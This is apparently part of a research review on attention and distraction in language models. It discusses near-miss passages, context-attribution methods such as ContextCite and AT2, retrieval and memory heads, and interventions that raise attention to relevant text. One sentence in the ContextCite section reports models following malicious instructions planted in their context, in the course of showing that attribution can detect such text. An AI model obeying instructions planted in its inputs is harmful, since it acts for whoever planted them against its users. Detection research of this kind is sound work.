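Long contexts weaken the signals even without near misses. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues placed filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups, to a total of 10,000 tokens, the lexical signal declined in Gemma-2-2b-it. The positional signal nearly vanished for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. The filler contained no entities to bind, so it could have weakened the signals only by adding length and diffuse noise.

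### A preference for the right kind of answer

The model can also use the question "In what year did Harlow Bridge open?" to look for a year, and both 1931 and 1954 are years. If a match on answer type adds 2 more points, their scores rise to 7 and 6. The gap between them stays at 1, but both move 2 points further ahead of the words in the pottery sentence.

Kukreja and colleagues looked for this preference in five open models. In each, they picked ten middle-layer heads that attended strongly to the answer when the context stated it but little to irrelevant context. They call these heads relational readers. They then separately varied the kind of word in the context and the relation around it. For the prompt "The capital of Germany is", one version put another city, such as Madrid, in a statement about a capital. Another put the city outside any such statement, and a third put a word that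 wasn't a city inside one.

The heads attended strongly to a candidate of the expected type even without the matching relation. They gave 0.194 to 0.273 of their attention to correct answers in the right frame, and only 0.008 to 0.012 to unrelated filler. In the Harlow case, heads like these would attend to almost any year near the question's subject, including the year engineers repainted the bridge.

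Kukreja and colleagues chose the heads partly for ignoring irrelevant text, so the low figure for filler is less surprising. The strong attention to cities in the wrong frame is more informative, because the heads weren't chosen for ignoring the relation, but it doesn't establish that those cities changed the answer. The heads also can't by themselves explain why irrelevant sentences, which got so little of their attention, lowered the correct answer's logit.

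### Does reducing the overlap between keys help?

If near misses compete because their keys resemble the right one, a model that compensates for the resemblance should retrieve answers better. Duvvuri, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *LUCID*, built such a model. LUCID computes the attention weights with the usual softmax but changes the values that the weights multiply. For each head it does the following:

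1. It rescales every key to length √d.
2. It computes the overlap of each key with every earlier key, pᵢⱼ = exp(kᵢ · kⱼ / √d − √d). The overlap is 1 for identical keys. With d = 64 it is about 0.0003 for perpendicular ones.
3. Working from left to right, it replaces each value vᵢ with yᵢ = vᵢ − Σⱼ pᵢⱼ yⱼ, where j runs over the earlier positions.
4. It averages the corrected values y with the ordinary attention weights.

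The subtraction removes from each token's value what a query equal to that token's key would already retrieve from earlier tokens. Duvvuri and colleagues derive it from a memory-update rule that erases the old entry for a key before writing the new one.

Suppose the tunnel passage comes first, the attention weights are 0.27 for "1954" and 0.73 for "1931", and their keys overlap by 0.37. The corrected value of "1931" is then its own value minus 0.37 times that of "1954". In the head's output, "1931" keeps its weight of 0.73, while the weight of the near miss, "1954", falls to 0.27 − 0.73 × 0.37, which is about zero.

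However, the result depends on the order of the passages. If the bridge passage comes first, as in the original example, the correction reduces "1931" to 0.63 and leaves "1954" at 0.27, so the right year's lead shrinks. In the extreme case, a head doesn't encode the type of structure and gives both years identical keys and equal weights. The later year then keeps its weight of 0.5 and the earlier one drops to zero, so the head selects the wrong answer in the original prompt. Overwriting is useful when a text updates a fact, but the tunnel's date doesn't update the bridge's. The example only applies the formula to fixed keys, and training may lead a model to form keys that avoid this problem.

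Duvvuri and colleagues trained models of about a billion parameters with and without the LUCID correction. In needle-in-a-haystack tests, the share of attention on the needle was 0.2845 with LUCID and 0.1817 without it. They trained the models on sequences of 2,048 tokens, then fine-tuned them briefly on sequences of 65,536 tokens. The models' accuracy after fine-tuning, in per cent, was as follows.

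| Context length | One needle, standard | One needle, LUCID | Several needles, standard | Several needles, LUCID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2K | 55.9 | 62.2 | 33.6 | 51.6 |
| 4K | 47.5 | 68.6 | 37.4 | 51.4 |
| 8K | 19.3 | 50.2 | 23.2 | 33.2 |
| 16K | 2.0 | 15.0 | 4.0 | 14.0 |
| 32K | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| 64K | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Extra computation doesn't account for LUCID's gains. LUCID makes training up to about 5.5% slower, so Duvvuri and colleagues gave the standard model 10% more fine-tuning steps, but the standard model's accuracy with one needle at 4K fell from 47.5% to 46.7%. They also found that overlap between keys, measured across the whole context, increased with context length.

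It is less clear whether LUCID helps by suppressing near misses. If it does, it should help most when there are several needles, because they compete with one another in a way that a single needle and its haystack may not. The gain was larger with several needles at 2K and 32K, but larger with one needle from 4K to 16K. The attention measurement is also inconclusive, because the needle's larger share could have come from general background or from a close competitor.

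LUCID may also be easier to train, which could raise retrieval accuracy even if overlap between the keys of competing passages was never the main obstacle. A standard head that attends very sharply passes back almost no gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the model. In a small experiment, Duvvuri and colleagues trained a one-layer network to copy its input and then to compute running averages. The standard version struggled after the switch, while the LUCID version adapted within a few thousand steps. Separating the two explanations would take an experiment on a fully trained model that changes only how much the near miss's key overlaps with the right passage's key.

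## Do attention weights show what distracted a model?

The easiest way to look for distraction inside a model is to see where it attends when it answers incorrectly. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, did this with Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before answering. They used simple arithmetic problems, each with an added sentence that resembled the problem but was irrelevant to it. One problem mentions a cat and a dog, and the added sentence gives a 46% probability that the animals have certain weights. The model attended much more to the distractor tokens when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly.

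They conclude that the model often relies on distractors, but the result fits at least three explanations:

- Attention caused the error, because heads copied material from the distractor into the model's reasoning.
- The model was checking the distractor in order to rule it out, and the error came from somewhere else. Lee and colleagues concede that this sometimes happens.
- A confusing problem produced both the extra attention and the error.

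Another of their experiments gives some support to the second explanation. They sorted distractors from several benchmarks by similarity to the question, and the more similar ones led to lower accuracy and longer reasoning. They suggest that the model uses the extra reasoning to check whether the distractor is relevant, which would mean attending to it even if the model then rejected it. The third explanation seems less likely for arithmetic this simple, although some of the added sentences may be more confusing than others.

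Adding distractors, text that resembled the question but didn't help answer it, lowered the same model's average score across eleven benchmarks from 58.4 to 32.7. Lee and colleagues added this text themselves, so they could establish that it caused the drop. But they didn't directly change the attention weights, so their comparison of right and wrong answers can't establish that the weights caused the errors.

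### Why weight and influence come apart

A token's contribution to a head's output depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. Suppose that a head at the last position of the Harlow prompt gives 0.7 of its attention to "1954" and 0.3 to "1931", and that each token's value vector affects only the logit of its own year.

| Token | Attention weight | Change in its logit per unit of weight | Contribution |
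|---|---|---|---|
| "1954" | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| "1931" | 0.3 | 6 | 1.8 |

The near miss gets more than twice as much attention as the right year, but the head favours the right year by 1.1.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) therefore proposed measuring the length of the vector that each token contributes, ‖αf(x)‖, where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the token's value after the output matrix transforms it. This corrects the ranking in the example, but a vector's length doesn't indicate its direction. A vector that raises the logits of both years by 5 is long, yet it has no direct effect on the choice between them.

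Attention sinks are an extreme case. If the first token receives 0.9 of a head's attention but has a value vector close to zero, nearly all of the head's output comes from the tokens that share the other 0.1.

A low attention weight on a passage also doesn't prove that the passage had no influence, because earlier layers may have moved its content to other tokens. Suppose an early head copies "1954" from passage B to the word "open" at the end of the question. A later head can then pick up the wrong year from "open" while giving passage B no attention.

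Finally, a head can write the wrong year without the answer depending on it. Researchers have found backup heads, which contribute little until another head is removed and then take over part of its work. If a backup head does this, removing the head that attended to passage B may leave the answer at 1954.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were debating this before large language models were common. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which reads text word by word. They compared the attention weights with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is removed. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the rankings were identical, was about 0.3 on film reviews and 0.16 on questions about CNN news articles.

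Jain and Wallace also searched for different attention weights that would give the same output. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", but the predicted score stayed at 0.01. They argued that highlighting the attended words is misleading if such different weights can give the same prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but not their argument from substitute weights. A model learns its attention parameters together with its other layers, but Jain and Wallace had replaced the attention weights without finding a model that would produce the new ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention can be an explanation without being the only one.

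They also ran their own tests. On one news-classification task, forcing all the weights to be equal lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960. The task hardly needed attention, so it couldn't show whether attention explained anything. In another test, they used the trained weights to guide a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On a task involving diabetes records, this network scored 0.753 with the trained weights and 0.404 with equal ones, which suggests that the trained weights contained information about which words mattered.

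*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questioned the premise of the dispute by asking why anyone would use attention to find the input words that mattered most when saliency methods exist for that purpose. These methods include gradients, which estimate how much the output would respond to a small change in each input.

Jain and Wallace found that, on film reviews, the correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37 in recurrent networks but 0.65 in simpler networks that processed each word separately before the attention layer. A likely reason is that a recurrent network has already mixed information from neighbouring words by the time attention is applied. Every transformer layer also mixes information between words, so attention weights in later layers may also fail to show which words influenced the output.

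### Removing passages from the prompt

The most direct causal test is to delete a passage and ask the question again. If the model answers 1954 with passage B in the prompt and 1931 without it, passage B caused the error in that prompt, though the test doesn't identify which attention heads were involved.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, turned this into a general method. They distinguish contributive attribution, which identifies the text that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies text that supports it. In the Harlow example, passage B contributes to the answer 1954 but doesn't corroborate it, since it gives the date of a tunnel. ContextCite measures contribution as follows:

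1. It divides the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. It removes a random selection of sources and computes the probability p that the model would still give its original response. It repeats this at least 32 times with different selections.
3. It converts each probability to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit.
4. It fits a linear model to the results, with one coefficient per source and a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. Each coefficient is that source's score.

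The penalty keeps the number of runs low, because a response usually depends on only a few sources. For one response about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

Removing random groups also helps when sources duplicate each other. Suppose two passages both give the tunnel's date, and either one alone raises the converted probability of "1954" by 5. Deleting one changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. Across the four combinations of keeping or deleting each passage, the average increase is 5 when a given passage is present and 2.5 when it is absent, so a linear fit without the penalty would give each passage a score of 2.5.

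When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted malicious instructions in the context and the model followed them, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. Such instructions distract a model much more strongly than a near-miss passage does, so the figure probably overstates how often the method would find passage B.

Deleting text also shortens the prompt and shifts the position of everything after it, and either change could affect the answer. A score near zero may also mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model already knew what it says. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this by fine-tuning models on some of the knowledge in the passages and comparing how ContextCite and three other methods ranked the passages before and after. For Llama-3-8B, the agreement was only 0.36 to 0.43, where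 1 means identical rankings.

Trinh and colleagues call such scores unfaithful because a passage that supports the answer can score lower once the model has learned the same fact. That is a fault if the aim is to find supporting evidence, but the lower score may correctly measure the passage's effect on the answer, since the model may no longer depend on it. The Harlow example avoids this problem because the bridge is made up.

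*Cited but Unused* (2026) also found that context use is easier to detect at a single token than over a longer span. It compares methods for telling whether an answer came from the context or from the model's memory. The methods are scored by AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Comparing the model's predictions with and without the context at the disputed token scored an average of 0.79 across six models. Comparisons over a whole sentence scored 0.67 to 0.70, and passage-level methods, including leave-one-out, scored 0.59 to 0.67. In the sentence "Harlow Bridge opened in 1954", most of the words would be likely whichever passage the model used, so averaging over them hides the effect on the year.

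### Intervening inside the model

Attention masking leaves the passage in the prompt but stops chosen heads from attending to it. The usual method sets the query–key scores of the blocked tokens to minus infinity before softmax, which makes their weights zero. If masking passage B in one head changes the answer from 1954 to 1931, the answer depended on that head's access to the passage.

Masking can also help trace how information from a passage reaches the answer. Suppose the model still answers 1954 when the last position cannot attend to passage B, but its answer changes when no position outside the passage can attend to it. The wrong year must then have reached the last position through an intermediate one, such as a word in the question.

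The same test could distinguish between the explanations for Lee and colleagues' result. If attention to the distractor caused the errors, masking it should correct many of the wrong answers. If the model was only checking the distractor, or the problem itself was too confusing, most of those answers should stay wrong.

However, masking a token also gives the others more weight. In the first section's example, blocking "1954" raises the weight on "1931" from 0.72 to 0.98, so a better answer could come from removing the wrong year or from the added weight on the right one. Masking can also give the model inputs unlike those it was trained on, which is Liu's explanation for why hiding harmless filler reduced accuracy.

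Ablation removes or replaces everything that a head writes. It has three common forms:

- Zero ablation replaces the head write with a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many prompts.
- Resampled ablation replaces it with the head's output on another prompt, chosen at random.

The choice between zero and mean ablation can change the result considerably. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of every year in any prompt that asks for a date, and a further 0.5 to "1954" because of passage B. Zero ablation lowers the logit of "1954" by 3.5, while mean ablation over similar prompts lowers it by about 0.5, which is the effect of the distractor alone.

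If ablating a head changes the answer, later computation depended on something in the head's output. But the model may fail only because the replacement is an unnatural activation, an internal vector unlike any that the model normally produces. Zeros are often unnatural, because later layers have adapted to a head's usual output. An average can be unnatural too. If a head writes +4 and −4 in some direction equally often, its average is zero, which it never writes. Resampling uses a real output, but it may bring in a year from the other prompt.

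Backup heads can cause the opposite error by making an important head look dispensable. Niu and colleagues used ablation to identify the heads that make a word more likely merely because it appeared in the prompt, so the same cautions apply to their findings.

Activation patching uses two matched prompts, so that the replacement has a known meaning. For the Harlow question, a researcher could do the following:

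1. Run a clean prompt, in which a harmless passage of the same length replaces passage B, and record each head's output.
2. Run the original prompt and measure the lead of "1931" over "1954" in the logits.
3. Run the original prompt again, replacing one head's output with its output from the clean run, and measure the lead again.

If the lead is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the original run and 1 in the patched run, the patch has recovered half of the difference:

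(1 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.5

This is evidence that the head's output carried a difference between the two prompts that affected the answer. Patching in the other direction, from the original run into the clean one, tests whether the head's output is enough to cause the error. The two directions can give different results. If two heads each push strongly enough towards 1954 to change the answer, replacing one head's output with its clean version leaves the answer wrong, but inserting either head's original output into the clean run produces the error.

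The result also depends on the choice of clean prompt. If that prompt contained a different tunnel date instead of a harmless passage, patching would show which heads carry the date but miss those that respond to any tunnel passage. Patching also gives later layers a mixture of vectors that no single prompt would produce. Finally, patching a head's output and masking what it reads can give different results for the same heads.

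Researchers often use these tools alongside direct logit attribution, which splits a logit into one term per head, as described in the first section, but involves no intervention. It measures only how much a head's output directly favors one answer over the other, a difference of 1.1 in the two-token example above. An early head that marks "1954" as the tunnel's date may score close to zero and still determine the answer through later heads. A late head may score highly but have no net effect, because a later layer cancels its output or a backup head would replace it if it were removed.

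### Predicting causal effects from attention

Causal tests require many extra runs of the model, while attention weights come from a run already completed. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' experiments with Llama-3-8B, averaging the weights over all heads identified influential sentences nearly as well as ContextCite did, but the same method did poorly for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. A plain average is therefore unreliable unless someone has checked it for the model in question.

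Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, calibrated the weights instead. Their method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient:

score(s) = Σ_ℓ Σ_h θ_ℓh A_ℓh(s)

A_ℓh(s) is the attention that head h in layer ℓ gives to source s, averaged over the tokens of the response. The coefficient θ_ℓh reflects how well that head's attention predicts influence.

Suppose one head has a coefficient of 4 and gives 0.1 of its attention to passage A and 0.5 to passage B. Another head has a coefficient of 0 and gives 0.9 to passage A and 0.1 to passage B. A plain average favours passage A, with 0.5 against 0.3 for passage B. AT2 weights each head's attention by its coefficient, so it favours passage B, with a score of 2 against 0.4 for passage A.

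Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned the coefficients from 2,000 examples. They ran the model 32 times on each example, each time masking a random subset of the sources, half of them on average, in all heads and layers. They then adjusted the coefficients to predict how the masking changed the probability of the response. Training required about 64,000 runs, but scoring a new response then took less than half the time of a single run.

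In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, AT2 consistently predicted the effects of masking better than averaged attention or gradients did. It performed about as well as a method that fits a new linear model to many ablations for every response, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from general instruction data worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

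For example, when Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head attended to the distances "27", "21" and "25", which all appeared in the response. Two other heads attended mostly to text that seemed unrelated. Averaging all the heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary word, but AT2 picked out tokens related to the response.

AT2 also helped with distractors. On HotpotQA, a benchmark that mixes two relevant passages with several irrelevant ones, Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the passages with the highest AT2 scores and asked the model again. The answers improved more than when they chose passages by averaged attention or by 32 ablations per question. Since the scores measure how much the model used each passage and not whether the passage was correct, pruning would probably help less when the model had first relied on a passage that only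 looked relevant.

These results show that attention weights contain a good deal of causal information, once a researcher knows which heads to trust. But AT2 has limits that matter for near misses. It adds up separate effects, so it can't represent passages that matter only in combination. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also note that attention helps form the whole range of predictions, not just the token the model produces. If a model gives 1931 a probability of 0.5 and 1954 a probability of 0.4, its heads may attend to both dates, and the weights won't cleanly separate the support for each. Because AT2's coefficients are fixed, it also can't adjust when a head's value vectors are small in a particular prompt.

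The choice of training examples may matter too. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) describes a similar method for models that reason about images. The method uses the attention of every head to predict the effect of hiding a region, and it learns only from examples the model answered correctly. It could therefore underestimate any heads that matter mainly when a distractor leads the model to a wrong answer.

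## How do the heads that retrieve answers come to copy the wrong entity?

A small share of a model's attention heads does most of the copying from the prompt into the answer. If a model answers 1954 to the Harlow question, these heads are the obvious place to look for the error. They may have copied the wrong year, or copied the right one but had too little effect on the answer.

### Finding the heads that copy

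Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, named these heads retrieval heads. They hid a sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asked the model about it. By their definition, a head copies a token if the model is generating a token from the needle and the head gives its highest attention weight to that same token in the needle. The head's retrieval score is

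|g ∩ k| / |k|

where k is the set of tokens in the needle and g is the set of tokens that the head copied. A head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model and counted a head as a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1.

Only 3% to 6% of the heads in each model qualified, and 45% to 73% scored zero. The scores of a base model and its fine-tuned versions correlated above 0.8, which suggests that the heads form during original training. In a long-context version of Llama-2-7B, 12 heads copied at least one token in every test, while the others were active only for some needles.

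Wu and colleagues then disabled retrieval heads. In one test, the model had to recall from the needle that San Francisco's best activity is eating a sandwich in Dolores Park. When all its retrieval heads were disabled, the model gave a fluent but invented answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. When only some were disabled, it mentioned the sandwich but left out the park. Disabling the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score on the needle test below 50, while disabling random heads did much less harm.

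These models are old now, but the main result has held up. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) also found that disabling retrieval heads destroys recall, while disabling random heads doesn't. It's less clear which heads count as retrieval heads. Two scoring methods selected sets of heads that overlapped by only 22% in a Qwen model and 47% in an OLMo model. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) found that the active heads change as the model generates its answer, and that other heads can't replace the ones active at a given step. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the copying score also misses heads that retrieve by meaning without copying exact words.

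The unrelated text is a bigger problem for the Harlow question. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still describes the standard test as inserting one answer among passages irrelevant to both the question and the answer. If those passages come from a pottery manual, a head that attends to any year will copy 1931 every time and score as well as a head that distinguishes bridges from tunnels. So a high retrieval score is evidence that a head copies, but not that it can choose between similar sources.

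Even in this easy test, models with no heads disabled sometimes copied irrelevant text. Wu and colleagues found that in these cases the retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the context. When the models invented an answer, the heads attended mostly to the first token, the usual attention sink.

### From the question to the copied word

To copy the right year, a retrieval head needs a query that describes what the question asks for. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024), Jin, Cao and colleagues traced how this information arrives in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. They gave the model a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and then asked for the capital. They blocked the last position's attention to one part of the prompt at a time, a few layers at a time. The last position depended first on the relation in the question ("capital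 of"), then on its subject ("France"), and only in later layers on the city in the context. In the Harlow question, the order would be "opened", then "Harlow Bridge", then a year.

A circuit is the set of components that produces a behaviour. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) looked for the circuit that Phi-3, Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B use to copy answers from a passage. They replaced the true answer in each passage with a plausible false one, for example by changing the Space Needle's location from Seattle to New York, so that a model answering "New York" must have used the passage. They then replaced the outputs of selected heads with outputs from a prompt about a different subject. Doing this for about ten heads reduced the average probability of the copied answer to below 0.05. One head in the circuit concentrated its attention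 on the answer, while others spread theirs more widely.

These heads depend on earlier computation at other token positions. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-8B copies a name and found that two groups of layers in the second half of the model do nearly all of the copying. They also stopped the words around the name from attending to it, while still allowing the last position to do so, by setting the relevant attention weights to zero after softmax. Unlike ordinary masking, this leaves the other weights unchanged.

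One prompt in the study lists "apple", "mouse", "Nobel" and "flute" and asks which is a person's name. When the surrounding words couldn't attend to "Nobel", the model answered "Mouse". In this prompt format and one other, the last position also attended much less to the name. Restoring that attention to its original level made nearly all the answers refer to the right person again. The final heads attended too little to the name because the words around it lacked information, so the error began earlier than an attention map of the last position would suggest.

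### Heads that use the context and heads that use memory

The model may also have learned an answer in training that conflicts with the one in the prompt. In the middle and later layers of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, Jin and colleagues found context heads, which promote the answer in the prompt ("Rome"), and memory heads, which promote the learned one ("Paris").

To identify context heads and memory heads in several models, Jin and colleagues ran each prompt twice, the second time with the false answer replaced by an unknown token. They inserted one head's output from the second run into the first and measured how much one answer's lead over the other changed. They kept every other head's output fixed so that backup heads couldn't hide the effect. Averaged over eight models, removing context heads raised the share of answers drawn from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised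 the share drawn from the context from 50.3% to 88.8%.

Basu and colleagues found a similar division. When they replaced the answer in the passage with something implausible, such as a hyphen, the model answered from memory. These answers depended on more than 30 heads and relied more on MLPs, and the most important components overlapped little with those that copied from the context. The head that normally locates the answer still attended strongly to the replacement. When Basu and colleagues increased the attention on the replacement in the most important layers, the model gave it as the answer in 92% of cases.

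Later work suggests the division is less clear. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) argues that the two kinds of knowledge are superposed, so the same head can contribute to both. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. Removing a fixed set of heads may therefore work only on some prompts.

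Harlow Bridge is made up, so memory heads have no date to recall for it. The conflict is instead between two passages, and context heads could support either year. Niu and colleagues point out that entrainment heads, which make a word more likely because it appeared in the prompt, can act without a conflict with memory.

### Three ways to arrive at 1954

In the simplest failure, the retrieval heads attend to the wrong span. Earlier layers have correctly linked each year to its structure, but "1954" gets the higher query–key score, perhaps because the heads don't encode the difference between a bridge and a tunnel.

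A retrieval head can also attend to the right span and still copy the wrong year, if an earlier head has bound that year to the span. Suppose passage B comes first, and an earlier head copies 1954 from it to the word "Bridge" in passage A. A retrieval head that reads "Bridge" will then write 1954. This can't happen in the original order, because passage A comes first and can't receive information from later text. But an earlier head could still mark "1954" as the date of a bridge. The retrieval head would then attend to "1954" because it matches the question, and its attention map would look the same as if the retrieval head itself had failed to distinguish the two structures.

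In the third case, the retrieval heads copy the right year, but the rest of the model adds enough to the logit of a wrong year to give it the higher total. If the heads add 3 to the logit of "1931" (the right year) and 1 to that of "1954", while the rest of the model adds 1 and 4, the totals are 4 and 5 and the model answers 1954.

Activation patching from a clean run, with harmless text in place of passage B, could tell these failures apart.

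| Failure | Year that the retrieval heads favour | Replacement from the clean run that should restore 1931 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the wrong span | 1954 | Attention weights of the retrieval heads |
| Wrong year bound to the right span | 1954 | Value vectors that these heads read in passage A |
| Right copy outvoted | 1931 | Outputs of other heads or MLPs |

If "1954" has been marked as a bridge's date, replacing the attention weights would also restore the right answer, so that case needs a further test. The researcher could swap in the key at "1954" from a run in which harmless text replaces passage A, so that there is no bridge to confuse with the tunnel. If the head's attention then moves to "1931", the original key caused the error.

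Researchers have run parts of this programme, but mostly on other kinds of prompt. He et al. restored attention weights, but they created the error themselves and used prompts with only one person's name. Gur-Arieh et al. patched the signals that models use to find the right group in a list, but they used unique entities. The closest evidence for outvoting comes from Basu et al., whose experiments included a head that attended to the context while the model answered from memory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) summarises earlier work as finding that copying heads lose the context they attended to and that feed-forward layers overwrite it with learned knowledge.

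### Raising attention to the relevant passage

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, tested attention directly in prompts with many competing passages. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, questions from Natural Questions with 20 passages each, only one of which was labelled as containing the answer. They scored every head by its attention to that passage while the model wrote its response:

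S = (1/|R|) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ

Here i indexes the tokens of the response R, j indexes those of the relevant passage, and aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from i to j. Zhu and colleagues averaged S over the dataset and called the highest-scoring heads contextual heads. Of the model's 672 heads, 37 scored above 0.1 and only two above 0.2. A contextual head doesn't have to copy anything, and only 5 of the top 20 were also among the top 20 retrieval heads.

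They then compared correct answers with errors, counting only questions that the model could answer from the relevant passage alone. When the model was correct, the top-scoring head gave 0.290 of its attention to the relevant passage and 0.125 to the irrelevant passage that received the most. When it was wrong, the figures were 0.106 and 0.202. Some of this difference comes from how they measured attention. The score includes attention while the model writes its answer, and a head that helps to write "1954" will probably attend to "1954" at that moment.

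In the next experiment, Zhu and colleagues changed the total share of attention π that a head gives to the relevant passage. They replaced π with π^τ and rescaled the head's remaining weights so that all the weights still summed to one. An exponent τ below 1 increases the share. With τ = 0.1, a share of 0.106 becomes 0.80.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 20 passages, no intervention | 59.0% |
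| More attention to the relevant passage in the top 20 heads (τ = 0.1) | 91.6% |
| Almost no attention to it in the same heads (τ = 1000) | 32.0% |
| Relevant passage alone | 84.7% |
| The 19 irrelevant passages alone | 27.6% |

The choice of heads mattered, since intervening on fewer than 20 random heads with τ = 0.3 improved accuracy by less than 0.3%. Intervening on too many heads was harmful, and accuracy fell below its starting level with τ = 0.1 on 600 heads.

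### Focus directions

This intervention requires someone to tell the model which passage is relevant. Zhu and colleagues therefore looked for a way to improve attention without that label. For each contextual head they trained two vectors, d_Q and d_K, which they called focus directions, and added them to every query and key. The score of token j becomes

(q + αd_Q) · (kⱼ + αd_K) / √d

where α sets the strength. They trained the vectors to maximise attention to the relevant passage, using prompts that contained no other passages.

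Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms:

q · kⱼ + αq · d_K + αd_Q · kⱼ + α²d_Q · d_K

The second and fourth terms are the same for every token, so softmax cancels them. (If the model applies its rotary position encoding after the addition, they also depend on position.) The first term is the original match between question and text. The third adds a bonus that depends on the token's key but not on the query. It can raise the scores of passages relative to the attention sink, but it doesn't add a new comparison between the question and each passage. In the Harlow case, the bonus for "1954" could be as large as the bonus for "1931".

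The measurements fit this account fairly well. With α = 0.2 in the top five heads, the top-scoring head's attention to the relevant passage rose from 0.21 to 0.31, while its total attention to the irrelevant passages stayed at about 0.51. Most of the increase came from the attention sink, whose share fell from about 0.10 to 0.03. Attention to the strongest irrelevant passage also rose slightly, from 0.16 to 0.18.

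Accuracy on the 20-passage questions rose from 59.4% to 67.1% when α was set to 0.3 in the top 20 heads. At α = 1 it fell to 45.8%, and the top-scoring head then gave the relevant passage and the strongest irrelevant one about 35% of its attention each.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the directions on HELMET, a set of long-context tasks. The table shows how many points the scores changed at 32,000 tokens with α = 0.2 in the top ten heads. For the base models, they used directions trained on the instruction-tuned versions.

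| Model | Recall | Questions with retrieved passages | Re-ranking | Learning from many examples | Long-document questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | +3.1 | −0.3 | +0.1 | −1.6 | not tested | +0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | −0.7 | −0.9 | +3.6 | +0.2 | −0.8 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.0 | +0.4 | not tested | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +0.2 | +1.1 | −0.7 | +0.8 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
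| Ministral-8B-Instruct | −0.9 | +0.3 | +3.0 | +0.6 | −2.8 | 0.0 |

The gain on the original task largely disappears here. The column for retrieved passages, the closest to that task, never changes by much more than a point. Even on HELMET's own Natural Questions test, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 2.7 points at 8,000 tokens but lost 0.5 at 32,000 and 1.8 at 128,000.

Some individual results were much better. With 20 heads and 64,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 48% to 63% on a needle test that includes other needles as distractors. However, its score fell from 31% to 28% on a harder version with long random identifiers.

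Zhu and colleagues report that 34 of 48 task categories improved under a positive or negative direction. This is weak evidence, because they tried four settings and counted a category as improved if any of them beat the baseline. If the four settings and the baseline differed only by chance, at least one setting would beat the baseline about four times in five, or in about 38 of the 48 categories.

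### Did too little attention cause the errors?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that distraction happens because contextual heads give the relevant passage too little attention. Their experiment with τ = 1000 shows that correct answers depend on this attention, since accuracy fell nearly to what it was without the passage. The successful repair is weaker evidence that a lack of attention caused the original errors.

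One reason is the strength of the repair, which raised accuracy above the level for the relevant passage alone and so did more than cancel the effect of the other 19 passages. The top-scoring head gave the relevant passage 0.555 of its attention when no other passage was present, but setting τ = 0.1 raises a share of 0.106 to 0.80. The same change cuts all the head's other weights by more than three quarters, so the benefit could have come from attending less to the distractors.

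The repair could also have worked for more than one of the three failures. If the retrieval heads had copied 1931 but the rest of the model had outweighed them, more attention to passage A could still have increased their contribution enough to make the model answer 1931. A better test of the cause would restore each head's attention only to its level in a matched prompt without the distractor. The reverse test would lower attention in the clean prompt to its level in the prompt with the distractor and check whether the same wrong answers appeared.

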